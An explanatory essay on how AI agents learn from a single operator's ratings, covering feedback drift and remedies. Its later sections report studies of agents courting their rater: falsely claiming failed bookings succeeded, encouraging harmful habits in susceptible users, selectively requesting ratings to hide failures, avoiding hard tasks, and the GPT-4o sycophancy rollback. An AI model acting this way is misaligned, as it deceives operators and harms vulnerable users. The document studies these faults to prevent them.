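Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is how well they will go if the agent follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does.

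Suppose a poor train booking is worth 1 point to the manager, a middling one 3 and a good one 5. A middling booking has an advantage of about +2 when the agent almost always books poorly, but about −2 once it almost always books well. The advantage of a good booking shrinks towards zero as good bookings become normal, so the manager's praise would fade even though they are satisfied. People may also rate less because they are bored, as some of Cobot's users may have been.

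COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method whose eligibility trace spreads a rating over earlier actions, treats feedback in this way. Without the trace, its update is

θ ← θ + αfg

with the same symbols as before: f is the feedback, and g is the change in the weights that makes the latest action more likely. If f is zero, the policy stays as it is, so fading praise does no harm. Measuring feedback against the agent's usual level does no harm either. When one action becomes more likely, the others become less likely by the same total amount, so the values of g cancel out if each counts as often as the agent takes that action. Subtracting V from all the feedback in a situation therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

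A method that treats feedback as a fixed reward can unlearn good behaviour as praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, which always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. They used many rewards in quick succession to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball. They also trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying below the one for moving. With COACH, the method they compared with TAMER, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison was informal, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

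#### When the yardstick matters

COACH's advantage depends on how the operator gives feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer marks each action as simply right or wrong, or scores only its immediate result. This is because COACH ignores the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. In one example, the first route gives 4 points at once and 10 a step later, while the second gives 10 at once. The second is better if later points count for less than 60% of immediate ones, but COACH still takes the first. E-COACH, a corrected version, discounts later feedback. The flaw matters little for separate tasks such as filing two invoices, but it could matter for a long booking in which one choice affects the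 next.

Treating an advantage as a reward is also less dangerous when the operator's standard is fixed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied feedback that compares an action with the best possible policy. The best action in every situation then scores zero and all others score less, so an agent that maximises these scores still ends up choosing the best actions. Errors in the learned scores can prevent this, but it often works well enough. The result doesn't cover an operator who compares each booking with the agent's recent ones, because that standard changes whenever the agent improves. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still relies on the virtual-dog study for its account of such feedback.

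Another remedy is to compare only ratings given close together. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used feedback from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three video games. Because they expected trainers to reward exploration early on and penalise it later, when results mattered more, their method compares behaviours only within a window of ten consecutive ratings, or about five seconds. It records which behaviour scored higher and counts small differences as ties.

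With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this approach outperformed learning from the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game. Combining everyone's judgements gave the best results, but an agent with one operator cannot do that. Ji and Chen inferred the changing expectations from plots in which similar behaviour received very different scores, but ordinary noise would also produce such plots. At two ratings a day, ten consecutive ratings would take the office manager five days, long enough for both their mood and their wishes to change.

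### Criteria that form while people rate

People can revise their standards even when the agent isn't learning. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and reports it among nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for a language model's output. The model picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded its answers with a thumbs up or down while a program called EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

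Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of mistakes, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. These changes occurred in sessions that lasted little more than an hour.

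In the proper-noun case, the model's ordinary performance lowered the standard. An office manager who keeps finding small errors in the agent's summaries may similarly come to accept two errors. The ratings would then rise without any improvement in the work, even if the agent never tried to influence the manager. In these experiments, people changed what they expected or accepted. An agent's conduct might also change what people want, but the experiments don't show this.

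It isn't clear how many of these changes last. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and ordinary users also adapted their criteria after reading outputs, and it asks whether this was real drift or a reaction to the particular examples. A manager who has just read three long emails may add "keep it short" to their criteria and forget it a week later. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that criteria may never fully settle, because new outputs keep raising new questions.

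A manager's standards can drift even when their ratings stay consistent. One EvalGen participant twice said they had given a bad grade only to match earlier grades. An interface that shows the manager their old scores could encourage the same behaviour. Letting the manager revise or withdraw old ratings would be better, and several participants wanted to do this. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for improving automatic scoring, derives the scoring rules from examples because users often can't state their criteria in advance.

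### How quickly to forget old ratings

An agent that expects drift should give recent ratings more weight. If it forgets too quickly, it follows the noise in the latest ratings, and if it forgets too slowly, it serves wishes the operator no longer has. A random-walk model shows where the balance lies. The operator's true score for some kind of work, x, changes by a small random amount between ratings, and each rating r adds noise:

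xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where w has variance q

rₜ = xₜ + eₜ, where e has variance R

The agent updates its estimate as in the example of the tense phone call, except that it does so after every rating. The best step size α, which is the weight on a new rating, depends on how uncertain the estimate is just before that rating arrives. If P is the variance of its error at that point, then once the process has settled,

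P = (q + √(q² + 4qR)) / 2

α = P / (P + R)

With a drift variance of 0.01 per rating and a noise variance of 1, P is 0.105 and the best weight is 0.095. That gives a memory of roughly ten ratings, or five days for the office manager. A rating from ten ratings ago still counts 37% as much as the latest one. The next table shows the errors that other weights would produce. The two error columns give variances, and the last column is the square root of their sum.

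| Weight on a new rating | Approximate memory | Error from noise | Error from outdated ratings | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 ratings | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.71 points |
| 0.05 | 20 ratings | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.34 points |
| 0.095 | 10 ratings | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.31 points |
| 0.2 | 5 ratings | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.36 points |
| 0.5 | 2 ratings | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.58 points |

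A rough guess at the drift rate is good enough, because halving or doubling the best weight raises the typical error by less than a fifth. Extreme weights produce much larger errors. The plain average of all past ratings eventually has a larger error than even the first row, because the weight it gives to a new rating keeps shrinking.

Sparse feedback makes the problem harder because more drift accumulates between ratings. If the manager's two daily ratings are spread evenly over five types of task, each type gets one rating every two and a half days, and the drift variance between its ratings rises to 0.05. The best weight becomes 0.2, and the typical error grows to 0.45 points. The model treats every rating's error as independent, but a mood can affect several ratings in a row, so the weight should be smaller than the model gives when moods are a factor. No single weight works well for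 an operator whose moods and wishes both change quickly.

A running average can also serve as a baseline. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that learns which product features a shopper wants to read about in review summaries. The system subtracts a running average of past feedback from each new score and learns from the difference. If the office manager became stricter and scored everything one point lower, the average would soon fall too, and the agent wouldn't mistake the new standard for a dislike of everything it did. But the average would also fall if the agent's work got worse, and poor work would come to count as normal.

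Roy and colleagues also simulated a shopper whose interest moved gradually from one feature to another. The system followed with a delay. It recovered better when it chose sentences partly at random than when it always chose those that best fitted its current estimate.

### Detecting a sudden change

The random-walk model suits gradual drift but adapts slowly to abrupt changes. If a new director bans first-class travel, an agent that gives each new rating a weight of 0.095 needs about seven ratings to close half the gap between its old estimate and the new score, and about 23 to close 90% of it. Change-point detection looks for abrupt changes so that the agent can discard old ratings at once.

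Suppose the manager normally approves of 80% of bookings, and the agent needs to detect a fall to 40%. After such a fall, a thumbs down is three times as likely (60% instead of 20%), and a thumbs up is half as likely. The agent keeps a suspicion score that starts at 1. It triples the score after each thumbs down and halves it after each thumbs up, but never lets it drop below 1. When the score reaches 20, the agent concludes that something has changed. Three thumbs down in a row are enough, since they raise even a score of 1 to 27.

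With these numbers, the agent detects a real fall after about seven ratings on average. If nothing changes, it raises a false alarm about once every 100 ratings, or every seven weeks. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

Testing for a change after every rating without allowing for the repeated tests causes far more false alarms. Li tried the common practice of running an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own detector limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often someone checks it. When stricter instructions changed how the judge scored, the detector correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. But its window for determining what had changed was 300 items, and the office manager would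 need five months to give that many ratings.

An alarm shows that the ratings have changed, but not why. The agent should therefore ask the manager a specific question, such as "Do you still want first-class tickets for the director?", because a clear answer gives it more information than the next ten scores.

### Asking, remembering and correcting

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested how far questions and corrections can keep an agent up to date. Their system, PAHF, works in three steps:

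1. Before acting, the agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is unclear and no note settles it, the agent asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the relevant notes and any answer.
3. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it. A language model checks whether the correction contains a personal preference and turns it into a short note. If a similar note exists, the model merges the two, and otherwise it adds a new one.

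PAHF keeps a separate memory for each user. The researchers compared it with an agent that had no memory, one that could ask questions before acting but not learn from corrections, and one that learned from corrections but couldn't ask questions. All four used GPT-4o.

The first test involved household and office tasks for 40 simulated users, with 30 tasks per user in each phase. The correct choice often depended on circumstances. For example, one user liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. The second test involved 20 simulated shoppers, with 45 tasks per shopper in each phase. The agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was wrong if it had even one unwanted feature.

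Both tests had four phases. In the first, the agents learned the users' preferences from scratch. In the second, they faced new tasks without any feedback. The researchers then reversed the preferences in the household test, so that the drowsy tea drinker now wanted an energy drink, and reshuffled them at random in the shopping test. In the third phase, the agents repeated the first set of tasks with the new preferences and could learn again. The fourth phase again tested them without feedback. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly in the second and fourth phases.

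| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than the agent with no memory. Its notes recorded what each user had liked, so the requests seemed clear to it, and it rarely asked and kept choosing the old favourites. In the shopping test it improved, but still finished about 11 points behind the agent that learned from corrections. It probably improved because asking one question per task had left many gaps in its notes, so it still had reasons to ask.

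Questions helped most at the start, when they prevented mistakes that the corrections-only agent had to make before it could learn. After the operator's standards changed, questions added about half a point in the household test (68.8% compared with 68.3%) and about three points in shopping.

Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections are necessary in a simplified setting. Suppose an agent must choose between two options in each of 100 tasks, and the user's preference switches once, at a time the agent cannot know. If the requests look the same throughout and the agent is never corrected, no strategy can average fewer than 25 errors. If the user corrects each mistake by revealing the right choice, the agent needs to make only one.

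That result assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that every correction is right. If the office manager corrects only one mistake in five, the agent will make an outdated booking about five times on average before the manager corrects it. The simulated users were also unusually clear. One told the agent that herbal tea used to be their favourite but that they had "completely flipped" and now preferred coffee. Unlike a falling score, a statement like this shows that the user's wishes have changed.

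Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF cannot handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. One irritable remark could overwrite a preference the manager has held for years. The agent could reduce this risk by keeping the old note with its date and asking the manager to confirm the new one before using it for anything expensive. It could also check its most frequently used notes once a month, even when it has no reason to doubt them. The manager can answer a question like "You used to want the earliest train. Is that still right?" in a few seconds, and the answer can reveal a changed preference that the agent would otherwise miss.

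## How an agent learns to please its rater

Doing better work usually raises an agent's ratings, but flattering the operator, hiding failures or keeping to easy tasks may raise them too. Courting the rater is any behaviour that raises the operator's ratings without better serving the operator's interests. For example, if a train booking fails and the office manager can't see the error, the message "all booked" will probably please them more than the truth, at least until they learn that the director has no ticket.

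### Why courting needs no intent

A learning method reinforces whatever the agent did before a high rating, including parts unrelated to the quality of the work. If the manager praises a correct booking whose confirmation ended with "Have a wonderful afternoon!", training makes both correct bookings and that sign-off more likely.

Suppose the agent reports failed bookings honestly 98% of the time and wrongly reports success the other 2%, simply because language models make mistakes. The manager, who sees only the message, gives a thumbs up to 20% of the honest reports and 80% of the false ones. In each round of training, the developer has the model imitate the reports that earned a thumbs up. Each round then multiplies the ratio of false to honest reports by four:

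new ratio = old ratio × (0.8 / 0.2)

Over five rounds, the share of false reports grows from 2% to 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone, but it requires a first false report, because imitation can only strengthen something the agent has already done.

Developers have seen milder versions of this with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model rewarded in training for replies likely to earn a "Love" reaction. Many messages that had earned one were affectionate goodbyes, and the model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!". The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses before training, 2.0% after a moderate version and 2.8% after an aggressive one, which was the only version that made the model say goodbye repeatedly.

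*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in a live product, describes several other shortcuts. The developers trained a second model to predict which replies would get a thumbs up. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor gave flattery higher scores. (OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update over the same kind of fault in April 2025.) Users also rated final answers but seldom rated the clarifying questions that came before them, so the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. An office agent trained this way could stop asking which of two suppliers the manager meant, even though asking would prevent mistakes.

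The share of praise also varied widely between kinds of task, so the predictor could score a reply by recognising the task instead of judging the reply. An agent that chooses some of its own work could exploit the same difference. Suppose the manager approves of 90% of train bookings and 60% of budget summaries. An agent that does equal numbers of each has an approval rate of 75%. If only a fifth of its tasks are summaries, the rate rises to 84%, even though the agent has not improved at either task. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that such predictors are unsuitable as a direct training target and uses them only to help rank candidate replies.

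### Weak points in one person's ratings

The most important weak point is the operator's limited view of the work. The simulated customers who thanked Kongsilp's agent for failed attempts had the same limitation. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) points out that developers can't hide such a blind spot from a model in training, because the model can learn it from the pattern of ratings. If false reports of success keep earning praise, training will reinforce them even if no one tells the model what the operator can see.

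Operators also judge too early. The manager praises the agent when it buys a cheap ticket and may learn only a month later that the railway won't exchange it. By then the praise has shaped the agent's choices.

Raters' preference for agreement is a weaker and less general cause of sycophancy than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses, using a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases the user was right, so agreeing was the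 better answer.

When the user made an unfounded moral claim or misjudged a conflict with someone else, ratings in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. People on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, as an operator does, whereas Community Alignment used annotators from five countries in a project about differences in values. The data closest to an operator's situation therefore show the strongest preference for unwarranted agreement, but they come from many strangers and cannot show how any one operator would rate.

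An agent can also learn to favor agreement from an automated judge, such as the one OpenClaw-RL uses to interpret messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one language model write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, then trained a small model on the scores. The request never mentioned flattery, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers tested 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement. On average, models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of tests when the instructions stressed these qualities, compared with 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. Another 20 qualities, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. As a simple precaution, a developer can check what the judge's instructions reward when the operator is wrong.

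Finally, an agent may be able to lower the operator's standards. An agent that keeps describing ordinary delays as unavoidable might teach the manager to expect less and give higher ratings for the same work. This would go further than exploiting a blind spot, because it would change the rater. The people who relaxed their criteria while grading tweets did so without encouragement from the model, so this is a real possibility. However, experiments on agents that court their raters have mostly used raters whose standards stay fixed.

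### Training on thumbs from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
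| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourages the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claims success, changes the subject or talks the user out of the booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure about doing something risky | Plays down the risk |
| Political questions | Hints at a political position | Agrees strongly, however extreme the position |

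The researchers had a language model write about 128,000 openings for these conversations, which lasted only one or two replies. Another model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down, so seven in eight had no influence on training. After each round, the updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. The training method, KTO, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly.

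The original model behaved well almost everywhere, but gave some poor advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one booking conversation, the trained model told a couple that it had reserved a rooftop table for their anniversary, even though the error message ended with an instruction not to give false information. In a therapy conversation, it encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. In the published version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report that the rate of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100% in the worst therapy topics. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

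The researchers also asked some trained models to reason in writing before they replied. A few wrote openly about exploiting the user, but most argued that the harmful reply was good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the doctors were wrong. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it can't establish whether the model had anything like an intention. But it suggests that an operator can't rely on an agent's own explanation to find out whether the agent has been seeking their approval.

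#### Finding the 2%

In the first therapy tests, every user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Williams and colleagues then ran tests in which only a few susceptible users did so, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

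One comparison used two profiles of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The profiles differed only in his character traits. When the profile described him as independent, the trained model advised him to explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as trusting, the model told him to shout more.

The model could learn to distinguish susceptible users from others even when the profile didn't mention trust. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use that difference faster than it had learned to use the original descriptions. When the opening messages revealed little or nothing about the user, the model had to rely on how the user responded. It was then harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

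In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of ratings that reward harm matters more than their share of the total. A large product can collect plenty of these ratings even if very few of its users are susceptible.

#### Tests that missed it and remedies that moved it

Standard safety tests detected little of this. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one for toxic language.

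| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on an action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

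The booking model had learned to make false claims, but it scored the same as before training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The tests contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour, such as a profile of a trusting user. In the discussion below their post, the researchers guessed that adding such cues to the tests would make the problem much more visible. For an office agent, this would mean running safety tests with the manager's own notes and history loaded.

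The researchers first tried to fix this by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained harmful. However, its test scores were much better than the untrained model's, which could mislead a developer into thinking the remedy had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, most clearly in therapy conversations, but no version was best in every setting. In booking help, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. After an error with film festival tickets, it told a user who disliked subtitles that they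 could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. That advice contains no lie for a filter to catch, yet the user never learns that the booking failed. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, since the ratings still reward the behaviour and it returns in a subtler form.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still produced harmful replies. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than slightly firmer ones, training can make the model more indulgent than any example in the data, even though each example looks harmless on its own.

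#### The objection that the users were simulated

No real person rated these conversations; testing with real users would have meant giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and risky actions always brought the user a pleasant experience. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, because the model can learn to identify those users. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human judgements led models to mislead the people checking their answers.

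The reply is convincing for a company with millions of users, some of whom will surely be susceptible, but less so for an agent with one operator, who may have none of the weaknesses the experiment assumed. The booking result applies best to a single operator, because it depends on a blind spot that almost every operator has. The therapy result requires a person who rewards the agent for encouraging their harmful habits. Later evidence from real users supports the basic mechanism, but the behaviour was much milder than in the simulation.

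### What changes with only one rater

When a model serves many people, flattery that pleases one user may annoy another, and their ratings pull the shared weights in opposite directions unless the model can distinguish them. An agent trained for a single operator gets all its ratings from one person, so training can fit that person's weaknesses without a profile or other clue to identify them. If an office manager dislikes hearing about problems on Fridays, for example, the agent may learn to withhold them that day. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but they expect the effects to become worse when each user has their own model. They think paid annotators are less vulnerable because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

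Sparse feedback slows this learning. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day and one fails each day, or 30 a month. If the agent wrongly reports success for 2% of these failures, it makes 0.6 false reports a month. A manager who rates one action in 20 will rate a false report about once in 33 months. Training on explicit ratings alone would therefore take decades to complete the five rounds in the earlier example.

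This protection disappears if the system counts a change of subject by the manager as approval, as OpenClaw-RL's judge does. Nearly every undiscovered false report, about seven a year, then becomes a positive example. Common habits would also spread much faster than rare ones. The agent chooses its tone in almost every message, so warm wording could receive dozens of ratings in a month. An agent trained on one busy person's ratings would therefore probably become ingratiating long before it learned to hide failures. This is a calculation from assumed figures, and no experiment has tested it.

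A lone operator also deals with the consequences for longer than the simulated users did. The manager eventually hears from the director who had no ticket, but the complaint helps only if the system connects it with the false report. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns but found that training became unstable, so their results provide little evidence about a working relationship that lasts for months.

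### Choosing when to ask for a rating

An agent that decides when to request ratings can make its record look better without changing its work. Suppose it succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks, and asks for a rating after 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures. The manager answers every request and judges every task correctly. The agent receives 63 thumbs up and three thumbs down, so its approval rate is 63/66, or 95%. Every rating is accurate, and the total is still misleading. In general,

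approval rate = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

where s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes after which the agent asks, and b is the share of failures. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, large changes in the quality of the work barely show.

| True success rate | Approval rate the manager sees |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% |

If the agent declined from 70% to 50%, the manager would see a fall of only five points and could put it down to chance.

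Ordinary training could teach an agent to ask for ratings after successes but not after failures. The agent often knows that a task has failed because it receives an error message that the manager never sees. If a thumbs up counts as +1, a thumbs down as −1 and no rating as zero, a request after a success earns +1 and a request after a failure earns −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to ask after successes and less likely to ask after failures. An agent could similarly gain by asking when the manager is cheerful and keeping quiet after a tense phone call.

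Inverse-probability weighting can correct the total if the software has recorded how likely each request was, but here the estimate of 30 failures would be based on three ratings. If the agent had stopped asking for ratings after failures, there would be no ratings of failures to weight. Requesting ratings at random avoids both problems, provided that a separate program, rather than the agent, decides when to ask.

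### Courting through memory

An agent with fixed weights can also learn to please its rater, because its notes may record which actions earned praise. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, a model received a memory of past actions and their feedback, then a new request for which the action that had usually been rated best was a bad choice. In one medical case, reassuring patients had earned good feedback. When the next patient had a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

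Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful option favoured by their memories in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the memory, which is good evidence that the memories caused the failures. Because the researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often such failures happen in use.

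Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers, giving it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that, between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A single rating was apparently enough to establish this habit, which would take many examples in weight training. If an operator gives only two ratings a day, an agent may therefore learn to court high ratings faster through memory than through weight training, just as it learns useful behaviour faster that way.

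In the refund case, the customer who gave the rating really did benefit, and the company bore the cost. When the rater is also the person the agent serves, as with an office agent, the medical case is a closer match. If the office agent notes that the manager gave five stars when it confirmed a meeting quickly, it may confirm the next one before the other side has replied.

When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories only as references and to decide independently, the models followed the bad precedent less often, but the average share of harmful choices was still 51.4%, down from 71.8%.

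### Agreement from profiles and long histories

An agent's memory can make it more agreeable even if the memory contains no ratings. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot, an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. All ten came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

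Each model answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic responses with no context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Without context | With real conversations | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
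| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a profile summarising the user increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations of similar length raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

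Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles on a larger scale, using 14 models and 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted agreement only when the user's claim did not warrant it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile's content.

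Long histories had smaller effects. Conversations that revealed something about a user raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversations were with a different user, while a long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 points. When such an exchange came between the profile and the message, the two together raised it by only 2.4 points. Putting the operator's profile immediately before each request may therefore encourage agreement the most.

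The two studies found effects of different sizes, which is unsurprising given how their methods differed. Jain and colleagues used real students and conflicts in which a flattering answer was easy to give, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, a wider range of claims and newer models. Both found that the choice of model matters a great deal. Neither trained a model on the user's ratings, so any habit of pleasing the user that a model learned from those ratings could add to the agreement they measured.

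An agent with a memory can also agree that something happened when it didn't. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests agents for over-personalisation, includes questions about plausible but false memories, false facts and exaggerated values. If the office manager writes "as I told you, the caterer has agreed to Thursday", the agent should check its notes and, if it finds no such message, say so. Agreeing would make the exchange more pleasant but could leave the office without a caterer on Thursday.

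Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for correction. An office agent could load the manager's preferred tone when it drafts a letter but not when it checks an invoice. How an operator asks also matters. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of those that invited it.

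## What happened when products learned from user reactions

Two companies have described how their products learned unwanted behavior from users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions several times a day, and found that the agent was avoiding tasks it was likely to get wrong. Both companies pooled reactions from very many people, so neither case directly shows what would happen with one operator, but both show how such faults arise outside simulations and what it took to notice them.

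### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

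OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these rewards, but simple arithmetic shows how the balance can tip. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The main reward scores a candid reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the candid reply leads by

lead = (1 − w) × 0.1 − w × 0.3

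At w = 0.1 the lead is 0.06, so training still favours candour. At w = 0.3 it is −0.02, and training favours flattery. Three separate increases of 0.1 in w would each look harmless but together reverse the outcome.

Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. The safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. In small A/B tests, where some users get the new model and others keep the old one, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for and no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

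The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if it has become only more flattering and no more helpful.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

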